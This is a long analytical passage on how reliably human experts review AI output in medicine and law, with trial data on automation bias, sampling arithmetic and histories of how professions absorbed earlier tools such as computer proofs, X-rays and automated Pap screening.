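The trial is much better evidence than a panel's opinion, but it took almost five years from the first participant to publication, and software changes faster than that. It also tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

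Hospitals can keep collecting results after they adopt a tool, which may reveal rare harms or problems with a new version. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* looks at AI in routine use in Germany. Without random assignment, though, better results may only mean that better clinics adopted the software first. Two non-randomised studies cited by the European Cancer Prevention Organization found 17 and 18 per cent more cancers with AI, and it is reassuring that the randomised MASAI trial also found an increase.

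### Why a verdict is a poor test

Legal work has outcomes too, but a verdict is a less reliable check on it than a confirmed diagnosis is on medical work. The verdict can depend on how convincing a witness was, or on whether the other side noticed a flaw, as well as on the quality of the argument. If an appeal court reverses the decision, what counts as the correct answer changes although the facts haven't. And no one can rerun the case before the same judge with a different brief.

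Cases that reach a verdict are also unusual. Boven and colleagues note that, under the Dutch insolvency rule, only contested cases reach the courts. Testing a system on judgments would therefore show little about how it handles disputes that people settle informally.

Researchers could still run trials of legal help by randomly giving tenants letters written by an AI system or by a lawyer, then counting how many kept their homes. The results would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether the letters stated the law correctly. A lower rate of interval cancer comes at no one's expense, but a tenant's gain may be a landlord's loss, so a higher success rate for tenants doesn't always mean a fairer result.

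Official records sometimes offer a substitute, as in Bae's work, but they show what people did rather than what the law required. Nine Korean companies seemed to support one reading of a disputed clause by calling themselves small or medium-sized for three years after it expired, but eight of them had repeated the same sentence from an earlier report.

### Small samples and rare errors

Reviewers can apply any of these checks to a sample of results and rely on the rest without checking them. Lawyers already do this when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. But finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence about the rest than it seems.

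Suppose a system makes an error in a proportion *p* of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

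*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

Utah chose 250 cases for doctors' review of early AI prescriptions. If all 250 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. A system that harmed one patient in 100 would have about an 8 per cent chance of passing that review, and one that harmed one patient in 500 would have about a 60 per cent chance. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean cases. That would cost about $275,000 at the Rwandan doctors' rate of pay, and a new version of the system might need another 30,000 cases.

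The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles, and 250 cases with no errors found rule out only error rates above 2.4 per cent. A low overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group of patients. If 1 per cent of patients have kidney disease and the system makes an error with 1 per cent of them, its overall error rate is only 1 in 10,000, provided it makes no errors with other patients. Reviewers would do better to sample the patients with kidney disease separately.

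### Which checks suit which results

Sampling works best for large numbers of similar results, such as leases, prescription renewals and mammograms. A new legal theory comes up once, so somebody has to judge it individually.

| Kind of result | Formal check | Source check | Expert opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Every step of a formal proof | Credit for earlier work | Whether the formal statement is the right one | Not needed |
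| Tax bill or filing deadline | Most of the calculation | Whether the rule applied on that date | Disputed wording | Official decisions, where they exist |
| Standard lease | Dates and sums | Current statutes | Whether it suits the parties | Later disputes, if any |
| Brief with a new theory | Whether it covers each required step | Every citation | Whether the theory is plausible | One ruling, which nobody can rerun |
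| Diagnosis from records | Clear guideline criteria | Current guidelines and studies | A second opinion | Later tests and the patient's progress |
| Prescription renewal | Dose limits and clear contraindications | Current drug information | Whether the drug still suits the patient | Trials and monitoring of many patients |
| Reading of a mammogram | None | None | A second radiologist | Trials that count missed cancers |
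| New use for an old drug | None | The studies behind the idea | Whether it deserves a trial | A clinical trial |

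## How reliably human experts review AI output

In most legal and medical work, someone eventually has to read an AI system's output and decide whether to accept it. Premise 3 depends on expert reviewers catching most of the errors. One reason to doubt that they will is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well doctors resist AI advice that is wrong.

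### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

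Doctors with sound AI advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval, 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice. Consulting the AI system was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

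The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below its unaided level.

Experienced reviewers are better at resisting wrong AI suggestions, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures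 were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

These experiments included far more AI errors than a doctor would meet in a decent product, and were designed to measure harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the benefit as well. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

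The sources strongly affected which advice the doctors took. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so the cases with a persuasive source may simply have been harder. Still, the result weakens the case that citations protect reviewers, because these doctors did look at the sources and were misled partly by them.

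The doctors might have done even better by copying CORA's answers. CORA alone was right on 87.5 per cent of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources. The doctors' 82.6 per cent comes from a slightly different set of questions, but other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI system working alone.

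Some evidence is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI system was wrong in 120 of them, through its own errors rather than planted ones, and pathologists made the diagnosis worse by adopting its error in only 12. In some of the 120, the pathologist would probably have misread the sample anyway, so adopting the error wouldn't count as harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't.

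Doctors reject some of what AI systems tell them, but they miss a good share of the errors, especially errors that look well supported.

### The same wrong mark, with two labels

It is hard to tell from these trials whether the doctors deferred to AI in particular or would have deferred to any second opinion. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the two possibilities by changing only the label on the advice.

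Researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers got work that deserved an 8 and others got work that deserved a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a human colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

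When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI system had. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the colleague group's gap. When the mark was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI system made no clear difference. The effect of believing the mark came from AI seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of those comparisons are uncertain.

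The AI label made review only slightly worse, and only in one direction. The larger problem was that teachers left much of a mistake in place whether it was attributed to AI or a colleague, even though they had the right answers and only had to add them up. Much of what looks like deference to AI may be ordinary reluctance to move far from a number someone else has written down.

The experiment was also easier than real review in one way, because the teachers had a checklist of correct answers and a doctor does not. It was less serious too, since they were marking an invented exercise in an online survey for a 50-cent donation to charity. If the pattern does carry over to real review, an AI system that wrongly refuses a benefit claim might face less scrutiny than a human official who makes the same mistake.

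### Reviewers who can't do the task

The people who review face recognition results vary a lot in skill. When police search for a suspect, the software compares a photograph with a gallery of known people and returns the most likely matches, which a person then examines. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes police guidelines that call this human step "arguably the most important".

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person gets 10 to 30 per cent of judgements about unfamiliar faces wrong, though some people are nearly perfect and others barely beat chance. A job that involves checking faces doesn't guarantee skill. In one study, passport officers did no better than untrained volunteers.

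*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements of facial similarity with those of six algorithms. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition, and those who scored highest agreed most with the algorithms. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't directly show who would catch an algorithm's mistakes, but it suggests that when a weak reviewer and a good algorithm disagree, the reviewer is more likely to be wrong. Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that organisations should measure their reviewers' skill as they measure a model's.

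*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test of review. In it, 110 Londoners judged 160 pairs of photographs, 16 of which showed two different people. They judged each pair first alone and then with the verdict of an algorithm that got every pair right. They knew that it had scored over 99.9 per cent on similar tests. Always agreeing with it would have given them a perfect score, but nobody got one. The participants improved with its help but often overruled it, and how much they said they trusted AI was unrelated to how much they improved.

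These volunteers had the opposite problem to the doctors in Pakistan. Reviewers can accept wrong output or reject correct output, and the second mistake becomes the more common one as the algorithm improves.

### A doctor who approves the plan later

Google has tested a form of review similar to what a clinic might use, with AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that questions the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks each message and removes any such advice. The system then writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later reads and edits this write-up, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

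Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, to a family doctor with a few years of independent practice, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. More experienced doctors reviewed the write-ups without knowing who had produced them. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7 per cent of cases, compared with 53.3 per cent for the family doctors and 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had no training in working under these unusual restrictions, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

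Review took doctors about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study, though this compares two separate experiments. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because AMIE wrote more.

The reviewing doctors sent AMIE's message to the patient, with or without changes, in 93.3 per cent of cases. But across all the groups, they judged that about 40 per cent of the sections they read needed a clinically important change. Most often they changed the plan, for instance by adding a test or telling the patient to seek more urgent care. They also cut AMIE's long explanations and removed details it had made up.

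But independent doctors who compared the notes before and after editing found no significant improvement in the quality of care. The percentages imply that the edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of 60 cases and worsened it in 13. Edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses more often, in 12 cases.

The reviewers may still have been useful. They may have been editing for a different reader, such as the patient or an insurer, and the independent doctors could also be wrong, since experts often disagree. Vedadi and colleagues also didn't plant dangerous errors to see how many the reviewers would catch, which is the main thing to know about a safety check. Still, the same reviewers using the same screen helped weaker work more than stronger work, and simple arithmetic explains why we should expect this.

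### Why review adds less as AI improves

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 2 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the correct outputs. A new version of the system then cuts the error rate to 0.2 per cent, while both of the reviewers' rates stay the same.

| | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
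| Errors caught | 120 | 12 |
| Errors remaining | 80 | 8 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 490 | 499 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | about 20% | about 2% |

In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they reject, the justified share of rejections is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

As *p* gets small, the second term in the denominator becomes much larger than the first. The reviewers reject nearly as many outputs as before, but almost all of the outputs they reject are fine.

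The harm from rejecting correct output depends on what happens next. If a wrongly rejected prescription only leads to a phone call, the harm is small. But suppose the reviewer replaces each rejected output, and one in ten replacements for correct outputs is wrong. With the older system, review would add 49 new errors to the 80 that remain, for a total of 129, which is still far fewer than the 200 without review. With the newer system, review would add 50 new errors to the 8 that remain, for a total of 58, compared with 20 without review.

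The assumption that reviewers stay equally good is probably generous, because people find rare things harder to spot. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people comparing pairs of faces missed a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. If the catch rate in the example fell from 60 to 30 per cent as errors became rarer, reviewers would find 6 of the 20 errors in the newer system's output.

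People may also put less effort into reviewing when an AI system seems confident, as *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment. The same people gave the system's predictions too little weight overall, partly because they overrated their own judgement. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that the gap between how well an AI system could perform alone and how well it performs with human reviewers will therefore widen as systems improve.

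### Errors that are rare but grave

Counting errors treats them all alike, and the best defence of review is that they aren't. Let *L* be the harm from an error that gets through and *K* the harm from rejecting a correct output. Ignoring the reviewers' time, review is worth having if

*L* / *K* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pc*)

The right-hand side is about 4 for the older system and about 42 for the newer one. If a rejection leads to a phone call and an error can cause a death, the ratio is far above 42 and review is still worthwhile. Review is almost certainly not worthwhile if the error is a typing mistake in a routine letter. A better AI system therefore weakens the case for reviewing everything, but it has much less effect on the case for reviewing outputs that could lead to someone's death or imprisonment.

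By March 2026, for example, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had involved a mistaken face match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. That is a tiny number compared with all the searches police run. But one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. A reviewer could have prevented her arrest by comparing the match with the other evidence, which takes no special skill with faces.

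Errors can also share one cause. Twenty errors in 10,000 prescriptions might be unrelated, or they might all come from an update that misreads one laboratory's kidney results. In the second case, the harm grows with every new patient from that laboratory until someone notices. If each reviewer had an independent 60 per cent chance of catching such an error, the chance of reviewers missing all 20 would be about one in 90 million. Catching one error can be enough to find the fault, provided the reviewer reports it and somebody looks for similar errors.

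But errors with the same cause may also be hard to spot for the same reason. If every faulty prescription comes with a real study that seems to support it, the reviewers may all miss the error, as many of the doctors did with CORA's better-supported mistakes. This reply justifies having experts review some of the output and pool what they find, but it doesn't show that an expert must read every result.

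### Time to review

Even good reviewers have limited time. At five minutes per output, one reviewer would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check 10,000 outputs. With the older system in the example, reviewers would spend about 7 hours for each error they caught, compared with about 69 hours for the newer one.

If a doctor needs 40 per cent less time to approve AMIE's work than to hold a consultation, someone who used to see 30 patients a day can handle 50, while an AI system could interview thousands. If a doctor had to sign off on every plan, the number of patients would therefore stay within a small multiple of what it is now.

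Live review is even harder to expand. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, which assigns every conversation to a general practitioner. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. The number of available doctors limits how many patients such a service can take, so Google's version lets the doctor review the case later.

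Reviewers who fall behind may also review less well. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on the machine when they had to hurry. An employer who handles a growing volume of AI output by giving reviewers less time per item can expect them to check less and approve more.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers also have to maintain skills that they may no longer practise without AI. The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI tools highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it for some patients but not others. The analysis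 includes only the 1,443 examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real drop of this size within months would be alarming. But the study was observational. Although the researchers adjusted for the later patients being slightly younger, they couldn't rule out other changes at the clinics that winter.

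Later evidence mostly points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. For experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres hardly changed, at 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 during and 27.2 after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 without it. But some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and after adjustment for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were about the same as before the tool.

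Across all 13 doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds of finding a polyp were 5 per cent lower after the tool was removed than before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 18 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher. The Polish estimate was a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The two studies used different measures and tools, but the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a loss that large. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre, found no decline in detection over three years in examinations done without AI.

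Loss of skill therefore seems possible but has not yet been established. These doctors had all learned to do colonoscopies without AI and continued to handle the instrument themselves, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a young lawyer who has only ever corrected AI drafts will become a good reviewer.

### Review designs that help

There is poor evidence for the popular remedy of having AI systems explain their recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about new products and ideas. Written explanations made the evaluators rely more on the AI system's recommendations without strengthening their own judgement. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, visual explanations did not stop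 biased advice from lowering doctors' accuracy.

A better method is to have reviewers record their own answers before they see the AI system's. This gives them something to compare it with and leaves a record of how often they were right before and after. Doctors in the CORA study did this and still gave up some correct answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI system's opinion came first or second, so the order may matter less than supporters of this method hope. Answering first also takes time, and a doctor who has to work out the whole case before opening AMIE's notes loses most of the 40 per cent of time saved.

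How an AI system presents its verdict has some effect on how reliably people review it. In Mueller and colleagues' face-matching experiments, some participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", while others saw a similarity score. Both groups were about equally good at telling faces apart, but those who saw only the verdict tended more towards answering "match" and missed more of the mismatches. Reviewers who see a score near the cutoff between match and mismatch know to check that case more carefully.

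Employers can also plant known errors among the real outputs, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. With only 20 real errors in 10,000 outputs, nobody can tell whether reviewers are catching 60 per cent of them or 20 per cent. If a hospital plants 200 errors and the reviewers find 120, it knows they catch about 60 per cent of errors like those, give or take 7 points. It can then retrain or replace the reviewers who do badly. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert, although going from 0.2 per cent of outputs to about 2 per cent is a much smaller change than the one in the face experiments. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the hospital must remove every one before it reaches a patient.

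The largest gains probably come from varying how much review each output gets. Suppose the newer system in the example marks 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. Specialists read only those, catch 80 per cent of the errors in them and wrongly reject 2 per cent of the correct outputs. They find 12 errors, as many as the ordinary reviewers found by reading everything, but they reject about 20 correct outputs instead of 499 and read a tenth as much. Sweden's breast-screening trial similarly used software to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

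All this depends on the AI system flagging the answers it is unsure of, and some leading models still guess instead. In the example, five of the 9,000 outputs that the system was confident about are wrong, and no specialist will see those errors unless someone also checks a sample of the confident outputs.

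## How professions absorbed earlier tools

American laboratories already recheck a sample of the cervical smear tests that looked normal, under a law that Congress passed in 1988. Smear tests are one of five cases in which a profession had to decide how to check work that a machine or a new kind of worker had partly taken over. The other four are computer-assisted proof, X-rays, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and software that sorts documents for lawsuits. These cases are some guide to what professions will do with AI, but it helps to know first why professions control their own work.

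### Two accounts of professional control

*The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, describes professions as competing for control over work. Abbott calls the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". To gain jurisdiction over a type of problem, a group must persuade legislators, the public and its co-workers that it is the right group to diagnose the problem, reason about it and treat it, while rival groups make the same case for themselves. A group may win full control, work under another group's orders, or share the task.

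*Medical specialty certification in the United States* gives an example from eye care. Doctors once left the fitting of glasses to opticians and jewellers because they considered it menial. When a better understanding of the eye made the work valuable, optometrists sought state licences to do it, and eye doctors tried to block them in the legislatures. The doctors also wanted a way to tell well-trained specialists from everyone else, so in 1917 they set up the first American specialty board.

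Abbott also thought that a profession's control over its work depends on how hard that work is to judge. Carrigan (2023), in *Metrics and comparison in a generative AI-infused university*, quotes a warning that if results are "too easily measurable", outsiders can evaluate the profession, and it loses control. Easy measurement also helps a competitor prove that its treatment is better.

The other account comes from the licensing bodies themselves, which say the state keeps bad doctors out because patients can't tell them from good ones until it is too late. *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2022*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards, describes the boards' work in terms of patient safety.

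The two accounts lead to different predictions about how professions will treat new tools. If professions mainly protect the public, they should accept a tool once it is safe enough and check it in proportion to the harm it could do. If they mainly defend their jurisdiction, they should welcome tools that leave them in charge and resist those that let others do their work.

### The Flexner Report as a test

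American medicine in the early twentieth century is a good test because doctors gained so much control so quickly. State legislatures passed more than 400 laws on medical practice between 1875 and 1915, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Promoting a More Adaptable Physician Pipeline*. In a 1910 report funded by the Carnegie Foundation, Abraham Flexner harshly criticized the for-profit medical schools and argued for science-based training. Many schools closed in the years around the report, some before it appeared.

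*Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the closures affected public health. It scores every American county by how near the closed schools were, how many graduates they used to produce and when they shut. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4 per cent, even though some doctors moved to fill gaps or put off retiring. Infant mortality fell by 8 per cent and other mortality by 4 per cent, probably because the missing doctors were badly trained and had been doing more harm than good.

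That strongly supports the public-protection account, but Abbott's account fits too. The surviving doctors had fewer competitors and more say over who could join them. Flier and Rhoads (2018), in *The US Health Provider Workforce*, describe the organisations that influence entry to American medicine as having "interlocking and often obscure governance relationships". The reforms also shut out many women, whose enrolment dropped when schools began to require college courses before admission. The mortality figures show that closing bad schools helped patients, but not that patients needed every restriction that came with it.

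The reformers controlled quality by inspecting schools and examining graduates. Nobody proposed that a board review treatments one by one. A doctor who qualified in 1915 would practise for decades, so one examination covered a great many decisions.

### Proofs too long to check by hand

Mathematicians had to decide how to treat proofs that relied on computers in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used one to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Human review had a poor record on this problem, since it took about ten years for anyone to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof.

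Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of 1,482 small arrangements of regions, and that a map containing any of these can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five. They proved the first claim by hand, using 487 rules. They used a computer to check the second, which took about 1,200 hours of machine time. Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, reports their estimate that checking one of the harder arrangements by hand would take someone about five years of full-time work.

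When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that August, the audience applauded politely. Many mathematicians suspected, or hoped, that the printouts hid an error. One department head refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. Ian Stewart complained that the argument didn't explain why the theorem was true, and mathematicians made the same complaint about AI proofs in 2026.

The journal sent the paper to two of the people best able to judge it. Frank Allaire, who had been close to finishing his own proof, checked the computer half. Jean Mayer checked the half done by hand, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through it with him. The paper came out in December 1977, but doubts remained. Four other mathematicians tried to check the proof in the 1990s, gave up after a week, and spent a year finding a simpler one, with 633 arrangements and 32 rules. They had worried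 most about the part done by hand, because nobody had independently checked all of it.

Running the program again would not have settled the matter. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier (2008) points out that computer errors usually come from programming mistakes, which a second run repeats. He instead formalised the whole proof and ran it through Coq, a proof checker like Lean, finishing in 2005, 29 years after the announcement.

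The proof of the Kepler conjecture put more strain on referees. Johannes Kepler wrote in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It combined a 300-page text with programs that did three big jobs, including proving about a thousand inequalities. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024).

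The *Annals of Mathematics* published the full proof in 2006, although the referees couldn't certify all of it. They were strongly convinced that the approach was right, and every detail they had checked closely was essentially correct. The editors adopted a policy that reflected this limit on checking. The code in a computer-assisted proof "may not be checked line-by-line", and referees would instead examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

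Hales was so frustrated that in 2003 he started a project to bypass referees. It finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 person-years of work in several countries, with about half a million lines of formal proof, compared with 17 million for the Riemann proof of 2026. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the original proof of a central estimate, and they were able to repair it. They also rebuilt much of the argument to make it easier to formalise, so the computer certified a revised proof and not the one the referees had read. A person had to translate one statement by hand between two proof checkers, and Hales calls that step the weakest link.

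Mathematicians stayed in charge throughout. They had no rival profession to fear, and the only officials involved were journal editors, who lowered their standard for checking code when the old one proved impossible to meet. Authors who wanted to remove the resulting doubt later introduced the stricter standard.

### How reading X-rays became a specialty

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. Surgeons and physicians took up the equipment as a sideline because it let them see a broken bone or a swallowed coin without cutting. *Early X-ray workers* draws on a German book of honour with biographies of 404 people who died as a result of the new practice.

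In radiology, the main dispute was over who should do the work. *The New Editors of the Radium Department* (1916), a notice in an American medical journal, reports that quite a number of physicians were by then working full-time with X-rays and radium. But the early specialists did not control the most important part, which was interpreting the images. Mody (1954), in *Editorial, The Practice of Radiology, Ethical Considerations*, recalls that for a long time most of them only took the pictures and sent them to other doctors, who worked out what they meant from the patient's other symptoms.

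Workers without medical degrees wanted recognition too. In Britain they formed the Society of Radiographers, which held examinations and pressed for proper training. *The Society of Radiographers* (1921) describes its members as taking images and giving radiation treatment "under the direction of medical officers". Doctors held six of the 18 seats on its council, as many as the radiographers. In *Refinements in Radiography* (1921), a woman who did this work complained of untrained operators and asked for a certificate like the diploma that medical X-ray specialists already had. She pointed out that the operator is always present and sees the conditions under which each image is made. But she did not want departments to run without a qualified doctor.

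Radiologists and radiographers both settled on examinations as the check. American radiologists got their own specialty board in 1934, nearly 40 years after Röntgen discovered X-rays. Radiologists came to read the images and radiographers to take them, the kind of settlement Abbott describes in which one group works under another.

Of the five histories, radiology's comes closest to the idea that a new technology creates a new body of expert reviewers. A radiologist examines nearly every scan in a modern hospital, but the radiologist's report is the first expert judgement anyone makes about the image. If an AI system writes the report, a doctor who then checks it is doing a kind of review that the founders of radiology never had to organise. The specialty board certifies the people who read the images but does not review their readings.

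### Pap smears and the daily limit

A Pap smear is a sample of cervical cells that a laboratory examines for early signs of cancer. Doctors began to use the test widely in the 1940s and 1950s. Pathologists could not examine millions of slides themselves, so laboratories trained cytotechnologists to screen them under a microscope and pass on the suspicious ones. The main danger is a false negative, in which the screener calls a slide normal although it contains abnormal cells, and nobody looks at it again.

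In November 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* exposed "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that rewarded screeners for rushing. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, Paxton (2010) quotes a pathologist who recalls that screeners were paid by the case and had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The public outcry led Congress to pass the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, according to *Evolution of Pathological Techniques for the Screening of Cervical Cancer*.

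The rules under this law regulate the reviewer's working conditions as well as the work. Nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours or spend less than eight hours on 100, an average of 4.8 minutes each. A pathologist sets a personal limit for each screener, often below 100 for weaker screeners, and reconsiders it every six months. A second person must rescreen at least 10 per cent of the cases a screener called negative, including some from women at high risk. When a woman turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory rechecks her negative slides from the previous five years. If a screener exceeds the limit, inspectors make the laboratory rescreen everything that person read that day.

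Rescreening a tenth of the negatives misses most of the mistakes. Suppose a screener wrongly calls ten slides negative each month, and a colleague rescreens a random tenth of all the negatives. On average the sample will include one of the ten mistakes, and there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that it will include none. Over a year it should include about 12 of the 120 mistakes, which is enough to reveal a careless screener but doesn't help the other 108 women.

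Some laboratories objected that the daily limit was arbitrary. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a national committee on the subject, told Paxton that the numbers had no scientific backing. She still thought the limits had done more for quality than the competence tests screeners must take, because the tests use unusually clear slides. States have kept adjusting the number. California's limit was 80 slides a day, and in August the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, proposed standards that would also set a limit of 80 for gynaecological slides.

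Automated screening arrived in the 1990s. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that the FDA first approved two systems, PAPNET and AutoPap, only for rechecking slides that people had already screened. In 1998 the FDA allowed AutoPap to screen slides before people did and to classify up to a quarter of them as needing no human review. Other systems mark the parts of a slide that a person should examine. In 2003 the FDA allowed screeners using one such system to review up to 200 slides a day, twice the normal limit. Regulators later agreed that a quick look at the marked areas counts as half a slide toward the limit, and as one and a half if a full examination follows.

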